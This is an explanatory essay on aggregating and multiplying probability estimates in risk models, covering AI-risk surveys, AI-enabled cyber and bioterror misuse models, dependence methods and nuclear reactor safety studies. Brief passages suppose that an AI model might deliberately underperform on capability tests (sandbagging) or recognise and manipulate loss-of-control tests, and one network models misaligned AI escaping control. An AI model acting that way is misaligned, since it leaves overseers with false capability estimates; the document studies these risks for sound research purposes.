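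*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues for taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities instead of averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get 1/3. Averaging log odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Scaling the three figures up to 100% would make the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

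According to the post, the arithmetic mean is exactly right when one expert or model is correct and we have no idea which. The arithmetic mean also suits decisions, because the expected benefit of a precaution is proportional to the probability of the disaster. If one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the geometric mean is about one in 90,000. Most people would still stay off the bridge, because the first engineer might be right.

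A commenter on the post replies with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. But in another case the tenth person may have looked up the answer while the others guessed, and the estimates alone don't show which case we are in.

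The best evidence for geometric means comes from forecasting records. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the arithmetic mean had 0.122 (lower is better). One likely reason is that people who give extreme probabilities often know more. A second commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same situation but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts and the best information, and the geometric mean gives their forecasts more weight.

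The geometric mean of experts' odds also changes with new evidence just as one person's odds would. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both then learn something that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Their probabilities rise to 25% and 96%. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, rises from 50% to 75%, the same as for one person who started at 50%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 50% to only 61%.

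But that 61% gives the experts equal weight, although the second found the evidence less surprising. Suppose the evidence had a 30% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance if not. The first expert would have given it a 12% chance of appearing and the second 28%, so we should now weight them 3 to 7. The weighted arithmetic mean is then also 75%. We give Bjorn more weight after the first step happens for the same reason.

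Neither mean is right if the experts have separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it, so the combined estimate should be 10%, which is lower than either of their estimates.

The Metaculus record gives little support to the 1.6% because it covers forecasts that people made for whole events, while most of the 5,000 products combine answers from different respondents. The survey's nearest equivalent to those forecasts is the geometric mean of the direct estimates, which is 23.2%.

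The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answers. When Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had to change the answers of 0% and 100% before using odds, because a single 0% would have made the geometric mean zero.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

Several commenters objected that uncertainty about a probability doesn't change the probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk is the arithmetic mean, 18%, and a person who has to bet before seeing the coin should use that number.

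The comparison with aliens does not hold here. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that the galaxy contains no other civilisation, and the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that. In Bates's survey, each product is already the probability of the event he asks about, so the average of the products is a direct estimate of that probability.

One commenter used the simulation's output to show that 1.6% is too low. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total probability.

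Bates replied that the whole distribution is more useful than any single average. He compared the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. The average risk of fire might be 10% a year, but the electrician's houses have a 50% risk and the others 1%, so the buyer should find out who did the wiring before spending money on insurance or repairs. This is a good argument for research into which world we live in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to use before we know.

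The survey probably also doesn't show how risk is distributed across possible worlds. A person who is sure that the risk is 50% and a person who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%. The survey records how much people disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. The claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3% therefore depends on treating random mixtures of their answers as possible worlds.

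### The world or temperament

People's answers can be correlated because they disagree about an underlying fact that affects several steps. For example, someone who expects AI to gain abilities in sudden jumps has a reason to think it will be hard both to align and to contain. Temperament may also cause the correlation, if some people give high probabilities to any alarming statement and others give low ones.

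If the respondents disagree about the world, and one of them is roughly right, we should keep each person's answers together, which gives 17.3%. If they differ only in temperament, the correlation comes from errors that we should try to remove. Random mixing doesn't remove them, because each mixture still contains six people's errors. Suppose temperament shifts all of a person's log odds by the same amount, and the shifts average out to zero across people. Then averaging the log odds for each step cancels the shifts, and multiplying the resulting probabilities gives 18.7%. On these data, the two calculations happen to give similar answers, both far above 1.6%.

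The same question applies to Carlsmith's reviewers. Of the 15 correlations between their answers to different premises, 13 were positive. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, two or fewer would be negative only 0.4% of the time. The person who did this calculation warned readers not to rely on it, and openly wondered whether it would have been included in the post if it had pointed the other way.

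The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same few reviewers' answers to six questions. A single reviewer who is gloomy about everything therefore raises all 15 together. Soares was such a reviewer, and he gave only one of the six numbers used for him. The other five came from splitting two of his answers of 95% evenly, one into two steps of 97.5% and the other into three of 98.3%.

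Some reviewers don't fit a simple scale from optimism to pessimism. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer who also arrived at 2% gave nearly opposite answers to the first and fourth premises, so their disagreement must be about more than temperament. To test whether temperament explains the other reviewers' answers, a survey could include questions about unrelated dangers such as nuclear war or a pandemic. If the people who give high probabilities to every step towards an AI catastrophe also give high probabilities to these dangers, temperament becomes a more likely explanation, although they might also all believe that governments handle every kind of danger badly.

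## Misuse risk as actors, attempts, success and harm

Estimating misuse takes more than a chain of probabilities, because many people can try the same kind of attack many times a year. Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, therefore multiply four factors for each kind of attack:

harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

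*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminals break into a small firm's network, copy its files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The paper estimates that without useful help from AI, 10 groups each attempt 200 such attacks a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That makes 128 successful attacks and losses of $102 million a year.

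### From benchmark scores to dollars

The method has six steps. First, the researchers choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are realistic, common and likely to become worse with AI. Second, they break each scenario into the four factors and divide the attack into steps. Third, they estimate a baseline for attackers without useful AI, mostly from incident reports and industry surveys.

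In the fourth step, the researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI) for each factor. In the fifth, experts estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI would add to the attackers' reach or success. The researchers ask them to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can reliably do, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with this AI would get into the network. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers and then revise them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Their answers link benchmark scores to each factor, so the researchers can estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

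In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the factors, using the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. For quantities, the researchers fit a probability distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If an expert thinks a group makes at least 50 attacks a year, most likely 200 and at most 1,400, the mean is 375.

### How finely to split an attack

To get the probability that an attack succeeds by one path, the researchers multiply the conditional probabilities of all its steps, as in the chain rule. If any of several paths is enough, they combine the paths like the alternative routes through a stage described earlier:

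P(success) = 1 − (1 − P(path 1)) × (1 − P(path 2)) × …

This formula assumes that the paths are independent, so Murray and colleagues separately calculate any step that two paths share. Suppose both paths start with stealing the same password, which works half the time, and each then has a 40% chance of success. Treating them as two independent 20% paths gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 32%. Murray and colleagues also give zero probability to paths they haven't listed, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

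Splitting an attack into many small steps makes each step easier to think about and to match with a benchmark, and it shows which step is hardest for the attacker. But an expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such break-ins, including methods nobody has listed. If she has to estimate methods one by one, the model will miss some. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could never happen. The researchers therefore stop splitting when they have data on a step's outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. They also leave out steps an attack doesn't need, and avoid counting the same failure twice. For example, they sometimes give "evading defences" a probability of 100% because the other steps already include the chance of detection.

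### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to the Delphi study, and nine took part. These nine estimated only the ransomware scenario for small firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles.

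With the AI of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It was below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another reason is that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the earlier example, if the range shrinks from 50–1,400 attacks to 100–300 while the most likely value stays at 200, the mean falls from 375 to 200. Some of the apparent decrease may therefore have nothing to do with AI, and the change in ranges could also hide part of the uplift in other scenarios.

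Human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because quantities have no upper limit.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the product would be 37 times lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the uplift in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The results for the other eight scenarios might also have been much higher with human experts.

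The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. That may be a sign of overconfidence, although the outlying expert could be right.

### A range of two hundredfold

Murray and colleagues publish detailed ranges for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts and the AI of October 2025. The last column is the top of each range divided by the bottom.

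| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $280,000 | $700,000 | $1.8 million | 7 |
| All recovery costs per year | $6.2 million | $77 million | $1.4 billion | 225 |
| Total harm per year, with ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 199 |

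The chance of success has the widest range of the four factors, although experts agree more about probabilities than about quantities. It is the product of the probabilities of about nine steps, so even moderate uncertainty about each step makes the product very uncertain. The most likely values for those steps multiply to 11%, or to 3.7% if the victim's decision to pay counts as a step. Both are well above the 1.6% in the table, because multiplying the most likely values of several uncertain factors generally doesn't give the most likely value of their product.

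For the same reason, the $103 million in the last row isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, which comes from multiplying best guesses without a simulation. An AI that could do every benchmark task would raise the range for total harm to between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

Even these ranges may be too narrow at the top, because the experts estimated the average damage from an attack, not the damage from the worst attacks. Murray and colleagues expect that using averages will underestimate total harm if rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

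The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Comparisons can be more reliable because some errors cancel. If the number of groups is three times too high both with and without AI, the ratio between the two risk estimates is still correct. But in eight scenarios the baseline came from incident data and human reviewers, while the estimates with AI came from simulated experts, so their errors may not cancel.

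### How the simulation treats dependence

In each run of the simulation, all the factors come from the same expert. This preserves the correlation between one person's answers, which Bates lost when he mixed answers from different people in his survey. But the simulation still draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges. Suppose she is unsure whether skill at benchmark tasks carries over to real attacks. That uncertainty widens her ranges for the number of attackers, their attempts and their success. If the skill does carry over, all three should be high together, but the simulation may combine a high value for one with a low value for another.

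The published ranges suggest that little correlation remains between the factors. If the four factors in the table were independent and roughly lognormal, the top of the range for all recovery costs would be about 200 times the bottom. In the simulation, it was 225 times the bottom. One likely reason is that the five simulated experts mostly agreed with one another, so drawing from one expert at a time made little difference.

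Holding the benchmark score constant removes part of the problem, because it also holds constant the AI's capability, an important shared cause of the factors. Someone who doesn't know how capable next year's AI will be can calculate the harm at each level of capability and then average the results.

This works only if the scores are accurate. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues warn that this would be a "massive common cause" of underestimation in all the models.

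The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses such networks. A modeller can represent a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, as a "parent node" with arrows to every step it affects. Murray and colleagues describe this option and copulas, which link variables without naming a cause, but left both out of the cyber models for simplicity.

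Murray and colleagues also ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. That is enough if attackers must complete the steps in order, since success at the previous step then implies success at all the earlier ones. If the steps can happen in any order, this assumption leaves out the evidence from the other steps that have already succeeded. In the earlier example of four steps in an easy or a hard world, assuming only the previous step gives 0.4 × 0.625³, or 9.8%, instead of the correct 12.0%.

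### More attackers and better odds

An estimate that leaves out the covariance between the number of actors and the chance of success can be much too low. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, 100 criminals each make one attempt a year and 1% succeed. In the other, 1,000 criminals each make one attempt a year and 10% succeed. The first case yields 1 success and the second 100, an average of 50.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts (550) by the average success rate (5.5%) gives only about 30.

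Including the damage per success as a third factor can widen the gap. If each success causes $1 million in damage in the first case and $5 million in the second, multiplying the three averages gives $91 million, while the true average total damage is $250 million.

The simulation avoids this error if the two cases differ in AI capability, because it handles each capability level separately. The error remains if they differ in something else, such as how well firms protect themselves.

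The covariance could also be negative. If AI lets beginners attempt attacks that used to require skilled criminals, the number of attackers rises but their average skill falls. Some experts in the Delphi study also thought that making many more attacks might be too risky for a group. Adding a positive covariance without considering these effects could make the estimate worse.

### Lone attackers and epidemics

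In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a similar model to estimate the risk that an individual or very small group will engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. His six factors are the number of people with a given level of education, the share who could make the virus, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

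He then supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%).

The probability rises about sevenfold, while the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Most of the additional people don't have a laboratory PhD, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He puts the chance of trying at 0.3 per million each year for people with the PhD and at 0.06 or less for the others. The average chance therefore falls as the group grows, even though AI doubles that chance among people without the PhD. An analyst who multiplied the new total by the old average, instead of calculating the three groups separately, would overestimate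 the risk.

Righetti's central estimate of expected deaths, the median of the simulated results, rises from 2,000 a year (90% range about 150 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). If the results are roughly lognormal, the means are about four times as high because the ranges are so wide, at about 8,000 and 58,000. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the average number of lives it would save should use the means.

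Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This is close to Righetti's result, but it isn't independent confirmation because they had read his analysis.

### Computer worms, estimated in two ways

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares a factor model with direct estimates of the same risk. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from computer to computer. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya damaged data around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost roughly $1 billion and NotPetya roughly $10 billion.

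The researchers asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful attack code that such worms need. Their factor model multiplies attackers' capability, willingness and potential damage. It implies that the expected damage from the first major worm of the year would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. Respondents also estimated the whole risk directly. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

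The two methods agree only loosely, because one covers the first worm and the other covers all of them. The estimates of total risk from the experts, the superforecasters and the report were also broadly similar, but their estimates of individual factors, such as how willing states would be to release a worm, differed widely. This can happen if people start from the same history and explain it differently. Someone who thinks 20 groups are capable and 5% of them are willing expects one attack, and so does someone who thinks five are capable and 20% are willing. They would disagree about the effect of AI if it made many more groups capable. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and reading an earlier version of the report may also have brought their totals closer together.

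### What the estimates can be checked against

The ransomware baseline is the easiest of these estimates to check. It implies that each group of about ten criminals collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per person before costs, which Murray and colleagues consider plausible. If the roughly 3,000 people in this business each collected about that much, the total would be about $600 million. An analytics firm estimated that victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. This reasonably supports the product of the baseline factors, but errors in the factors could offset one another, and the comparison doesn't test the uplift from AI.

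Murray and colleagues also tested a reviewer by changing three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model. They warned him that some might be false, and he objected to all three. For example, they had raised the probability of one step from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. He could evidently spot large changes, but the test doesn't show whether he would notice smaller ones, which can still matter when the probabilities are multiplied.

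The researchers want to check the uplift by publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. They also suggest looking for changes in the number of attacks that security companies record. One of their models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will increase enough for those companies to notice. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so an increase would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability.

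In the biological model, researchers can test whether AI helps people with laboratory work by giving it to some volunteers and not others, and Righetti defines his capability threshold by the result of such a trial. No such trial can measure how many people would attempt mass murder. The final probability is also almost impossible to check. The chance of fifty years without an epidemic would be 93% if the annual risk were 0.15% and 61% if it were 1%, so such a record would favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1.

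In its 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional forecasts of the whole event. This avoids multiplying factors, but researchers can still score such forecasts only if the condition comes true.

The worm survey's forecasts for 2026 also can't be scored if neither of the conditions they assumed holds. Respondents gave one forecast assuming that AI stopped improving, and another assuming that it reached the threshold and was freely available without safeguards. AI did improve, especially at writing attack code, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. But when Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, they didn't think AI had met the threshold, and nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

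The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach the threshold are easier to check. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

Murray and colleagues think their method could also apply to loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only for cyberattacks. Loss of control has no pre-AI rate that modellers could use as a baseline and multiply. Modellers also have no record of past attempts, as they do for ransomware, and would have to estimate nearly every factor from judgement and from tests that a capable model might recognise and manipulate.

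## Ways to model dependence between factors

A forecaster who doubts that her factors are independent can allow for dependence in several ways. One method requires no knowledge of how the factors are connected, but it gives only a range. The others can give a single answer if she first estimates the connections.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Suppose four steps each have a 40% chance, and the forecaster has no idea whether one makes another more likely. All four can't happen more often than any one of them does, so the joint probability is at most 40%. For the lower limit, she can consider how the chain might break. Each step has a 60% chance of not happening. The chance that at least one fails to happen is highest when the failures overlap as little as possible, and it can then equal their sum, up to a limit of 100%. Here the sum is 240%, so the failures can cover every case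 and the joint probability can be zero. For n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest of the pᵢ

These are the Fréchet bounds, and both can be reached. If all four steps happen in the same four of ten equally likely futures, the chain has a 40% probability. If the first step happens only in futures 1 to 4 and the second only in futures 5 to 8, the chain never happens.

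A range from 0 to 40% is little help in choosing between 2.6% and 12.0%. The bounds are much tighter when every step is likely. Four steps at 95% have a joint probability between 80% and 95%, however they depend on each other. The bounds are also useful for rare disasters. If each of four routes to disaster has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is between 1% and 4%. A single small factor also limits the probability of a whole chain. If a disaster requires thieves to steal a model, and the chance of that is 2%, the chain's probability can't exceed 2%, whatever the correlations.

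The forecaster may know each probability only within a range. If each of four steps has a probability between 90% and 97%, she uses the low ends for the lower bound and the high ends for the upper one, and gets 60% to 97%. Iskandar (2026) extends the idea to quantities whose whole distributions are uncertain in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*. For each quantity, the analyst draws two cumulative curves, together called a probability box or p-box, which give the lowest and highest possible probability that the quantity is below any given value. For example, if she knows only that an infection rate lies between 0.02% and 0.32% with a median of 0.16%, the chance that it is below 0.1% could be anything from 0 to 50%.

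In Iskandar's example, inspectors test ten animals from an imported herd, and an infected herd that passes could start an outbreak. The uncertain factors are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak, and the test's accuracy on sick and on healthy animals. Iskandar cuts each factor's distribution into 20 slices of 5% probability, which makes 160,000 combinations, and finds the lowest and highest loss within each combination. Dependence affects only how much probability each combination gets. If the factors are independent, a combination's probability is the product of its slices' probabilities. If the dependence is unknown, an optimisation program searches for the allocations of probability that make a large loss most likely and least likely, while keeping each slice at 5%.

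If the factors are independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 47.7%. When Iskandar leaves the connection between the test's accuracy and the other two factors unknown, the upper limit rises to 52.5%. The change is small because the p-boxes for the infection rate and the outbreak cost had already made the range very wide. Even knowing exactly how the factors were connected would leave a range almost 50 percentage points wide.

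### Estimating the shared cause first

If the forecaster can name a shared cause, she can divide it into scenarios, multiply the factors within each one, and average the products, weighted by the probability of each scenario, as in the earlier example of the easy and hard worlds. The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. The table shows an invented example in which the shared cause is the pace of AI progress.

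| Progress | Probability | Someone builds a dangerous system | Safeguards fail | Response comes too late | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Steady | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Fast | 20% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Weighted average | | 41% | 23% | 30% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the three averages in the last row would give 2.8%, less than half the correct 6.6%. The fast scenario contributes 5.4 of those 6.6 percentage points, so more research would help most there. Better estimates for slow progress would hardly change the total, but moving ten points of probability from steady to fast progress would raise it to 9.1%.

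Factors can still be correlated within a broad scenario. "Fast" might cover two equally likely cases, one with factors of 85%, 30% and 40% and the other with 95%, 70% and 80%. The averages for the fast row stay the same, but its product rises from 27% to 32%, and the total rises to 7.6%. The forecaster could keep splitting scenarios, but she soon won't know how they differ. Adding a second shared cause also requires many more estimates. Three levels of progress and three levels of government competence make nine scenarios, which require 27 estimates for the same three factors.

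### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses for cyberattacks, reduces that work by letting each factor depend on only some of the others. Each factor is a node, and the nodes with arrows pointing to it are its parents. A node without parents has an ordinary probability. Every other node has a table with a probability for each combination of its parents' states.

Suppose a network has three nodes: whether developers are racing one another, whether a model has a dangerous flaw, and whether its developer releases the model. Racing makes both a flaw and a release more likely. A flaw makes release less likely, because the developer may notice it. Racing is therefore a parent of the other two nodes, and the flaw is also a parent of release.

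| Node | Situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | | 50% |
| Model has a flaw | Race | 40% |
| | No race | 20% |
| Developer releases it | Race, flaw | 60% |
| | Race, no flaw | 90% |
| | No race, flaw | 10% |
| | No race, no flaw | 80% |

The probability that the developer releases a flawed model is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 13%. Multiplying the overall probabilities of a flaw (30%) and of release (72%) would give 21.6%, which is too high because the deterrent effect of a flaw outweighs the effect of racing. The network can also be used to infer whether there was a race. If a developer has released a flawed model, the probability that there was a race is 0.12/0.13, or 92%.

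In 2022 an entrant in the Future Fund contest that Bates also entered built an 11-node network to model misaligned AI. It gave a 1.68% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, or 5.32% if people have built artificial general intelligence. The chance by 2100 was 6.53%, higher than the 1.68% for 2070 because the entrant assumed that the probabilities of the starting nodes would keep growing at about the same rate.

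The network takes many of its inputs from Carlsmith, but its structure is different. Whether anyone finds a workable design affects four other nodes: whether people build the AI, whether it has misaligned goals, whether it can escape control and whether it has enough power to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of an incentive to build and use such a system at 80%. In the network, it stays at 80% if the dangers are hidden, but falls to 1% if people can see that the AI has misaligned goals and could escape control.

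The shared effect of the design roughly triples the estimate, and people's reaction to visible danger cuts it nearly in half. With the central values for 2070 and no simulation, the network gives about 1.6%. If we treat its nodes as independent and multiply their overall probabilities, we get about 0.5%, because that leaves out the shared effect of the design. If we keep the arrows but remove people's reaction to danger by holding the incentive at 80% in every case, we get 2.9%.

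Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The network treats a workable design and affordable computing power as independent, each with a 65% chance by 2070, so the chance of both is 42%. Carlsmith gave 65% to a single premise that covered both. If the two conditions always held together, the estimate would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. The estimate is also proportional to a number that nobody has studied much, the 20% chance that the world's systems give an AI the means to cause a catastrophe. The entrant, who specialises in modelling inference and not in AI, described several such inputs as placeholders for experts to replace.

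### Copulas

Scenarios and networks suit events that either happen or don't, while copulas suit quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, when the forecaster has a distribution for each but no model of what connects them. A copula specifies how the quantities' percentiles vary together. In each run, a simulation draws linked percentiles, perhaps the 90th for the number of attackers and the 80th for the number of attempts, and looks up the corresponding value in each distribution. This links the quantities without changing their separate distributions. By Sklar's theorem, we can describe any joint distribution as separate distributions plus a copula.

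The forecaster has to choose a type of copula as well as the correlations, and two types with the same correlation can differ greatly at the extremes. This matters because a long product depends heavily on the cases where every factor is extreme. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.5 under a Gaussian copula, the most common type, then when the first is in its top 1%, the second is in its own top 1% about 13% of the time. For the top 0.1%, this falls to 5%. With a t-copula, another standard type, the figures can be 29% and 26%, so the most extreme values occur together much more often. Forecasters can't tell from ordinary data which copula is right, since a hundred observations include only about one from the top 1%.

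Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies copulas to an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each stage has an AI version that usually performs better but has a small chance of a different, sometimes extreme, kind of failure. Because nobody has long records of AI failures, Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies, such as older warehouse robots, and making their tails heavier.

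| | No AI | AI in the warehouse only | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Chance of a loss above 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 50 | 45 | 63 |

Using AI everywhere makes large losses rarer but makes the worst ones worse, so a firm that looked only at how often losses exceed 30 would miss the danger. The numbers are only illustrative, since the total appears to add a percentage forecast error to the time taken by the other two stages. Perrier lists several types of copula but simulates only the Gaussian one, so the heavy tail in the table comes mostly from the assumed AI failures, not from how the stages are joined. Perrier also simulates the business as a series of states, such as normal operation and major failure, with a probability of moving from one to another. In that version, using AI everywhere raises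 the chance of a very large loss from 4% to 11%. The two models use different thresholds and inputs, so their disagreement doesn't establish which is better, but it shows how much the results can depend on the modeller's choices.

### Pumps that fail together

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen, used event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to which safety systems work. It used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 5. That meant a chance of about one in 200 each year across the 100 reactors expected to be running by 1980.

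Reactors have spare pumps, valves and generators so that a single failure does no harm. But one cause can disable all the spares, which engineers call common-cause failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, contamination and bad maintenance as examples. The beta-factor model splits a component's failures into a fraction β that it shares with its spares and a remainder that is independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 0.1. The shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or once in 10,000 demands. Independent failures of both add 0.0009², or less than one in a million. Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates would give one in a million, which is about 100 times too low.

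β is roughly the conditional probability that the second pump fails if the first has failed, so the model is a simple way to put the chain rule into practice. It also shows why adding more spares soon stops helping. With a third pump, the independent calculation falls to one in a billion, while the beta-factor estimate stays at about one in 10,000. This is too pessimistic if a shared cause sometimes disables only two of the three. More detailed models have a separate fraction for each number of components that fail together, and engineers estimate these from international records of past failures.

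Rasmussen's team used a cruder method for some shared failures, taking the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate. They applied it to the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which slow the reaction, would all fail. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 times, so the low estimate, which treated the rods as independent, was one in a trillion. The high estimate assumed that when one rod failed, all three did so 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of the two is one in a billion.

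The physicist Harold Lewis led a review of the study for the NRC. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody had reason to believe that the truth lay midway between the two figures on a log scale. The arithmetic mean would have been about one in two million, 500 times the geometric mean. Bates's survey result depended on the same choice between means. Where data are lacking, Lewis and colleagues preferred to report bounds and carry them through the calculation, if the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. They also cited a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany that found its entire emergency shutdown system out of order. That single failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five times the study's estimate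 for such systems.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5. The study's poor handling of shared causes would make the estimate too low, while giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident would make it too high. The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. According to the campaign group WISE International, it also said it did not consider the overall estimate of accident risk reliable.

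The study's defenders disagreed with its critics about the estimate but agreed that its authors had been overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written in reply to the critics, concluded that the average was most likely 12 times too high, but that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By the mid-2010s, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. The predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied 0.75 core melts over that time. How badly the prediction failed depends on what we count.

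| What is counted | Number | Observed rate, per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 rate were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors with core damage, on a broad count | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Those three sites | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| American reactors of the types studied | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 18% |

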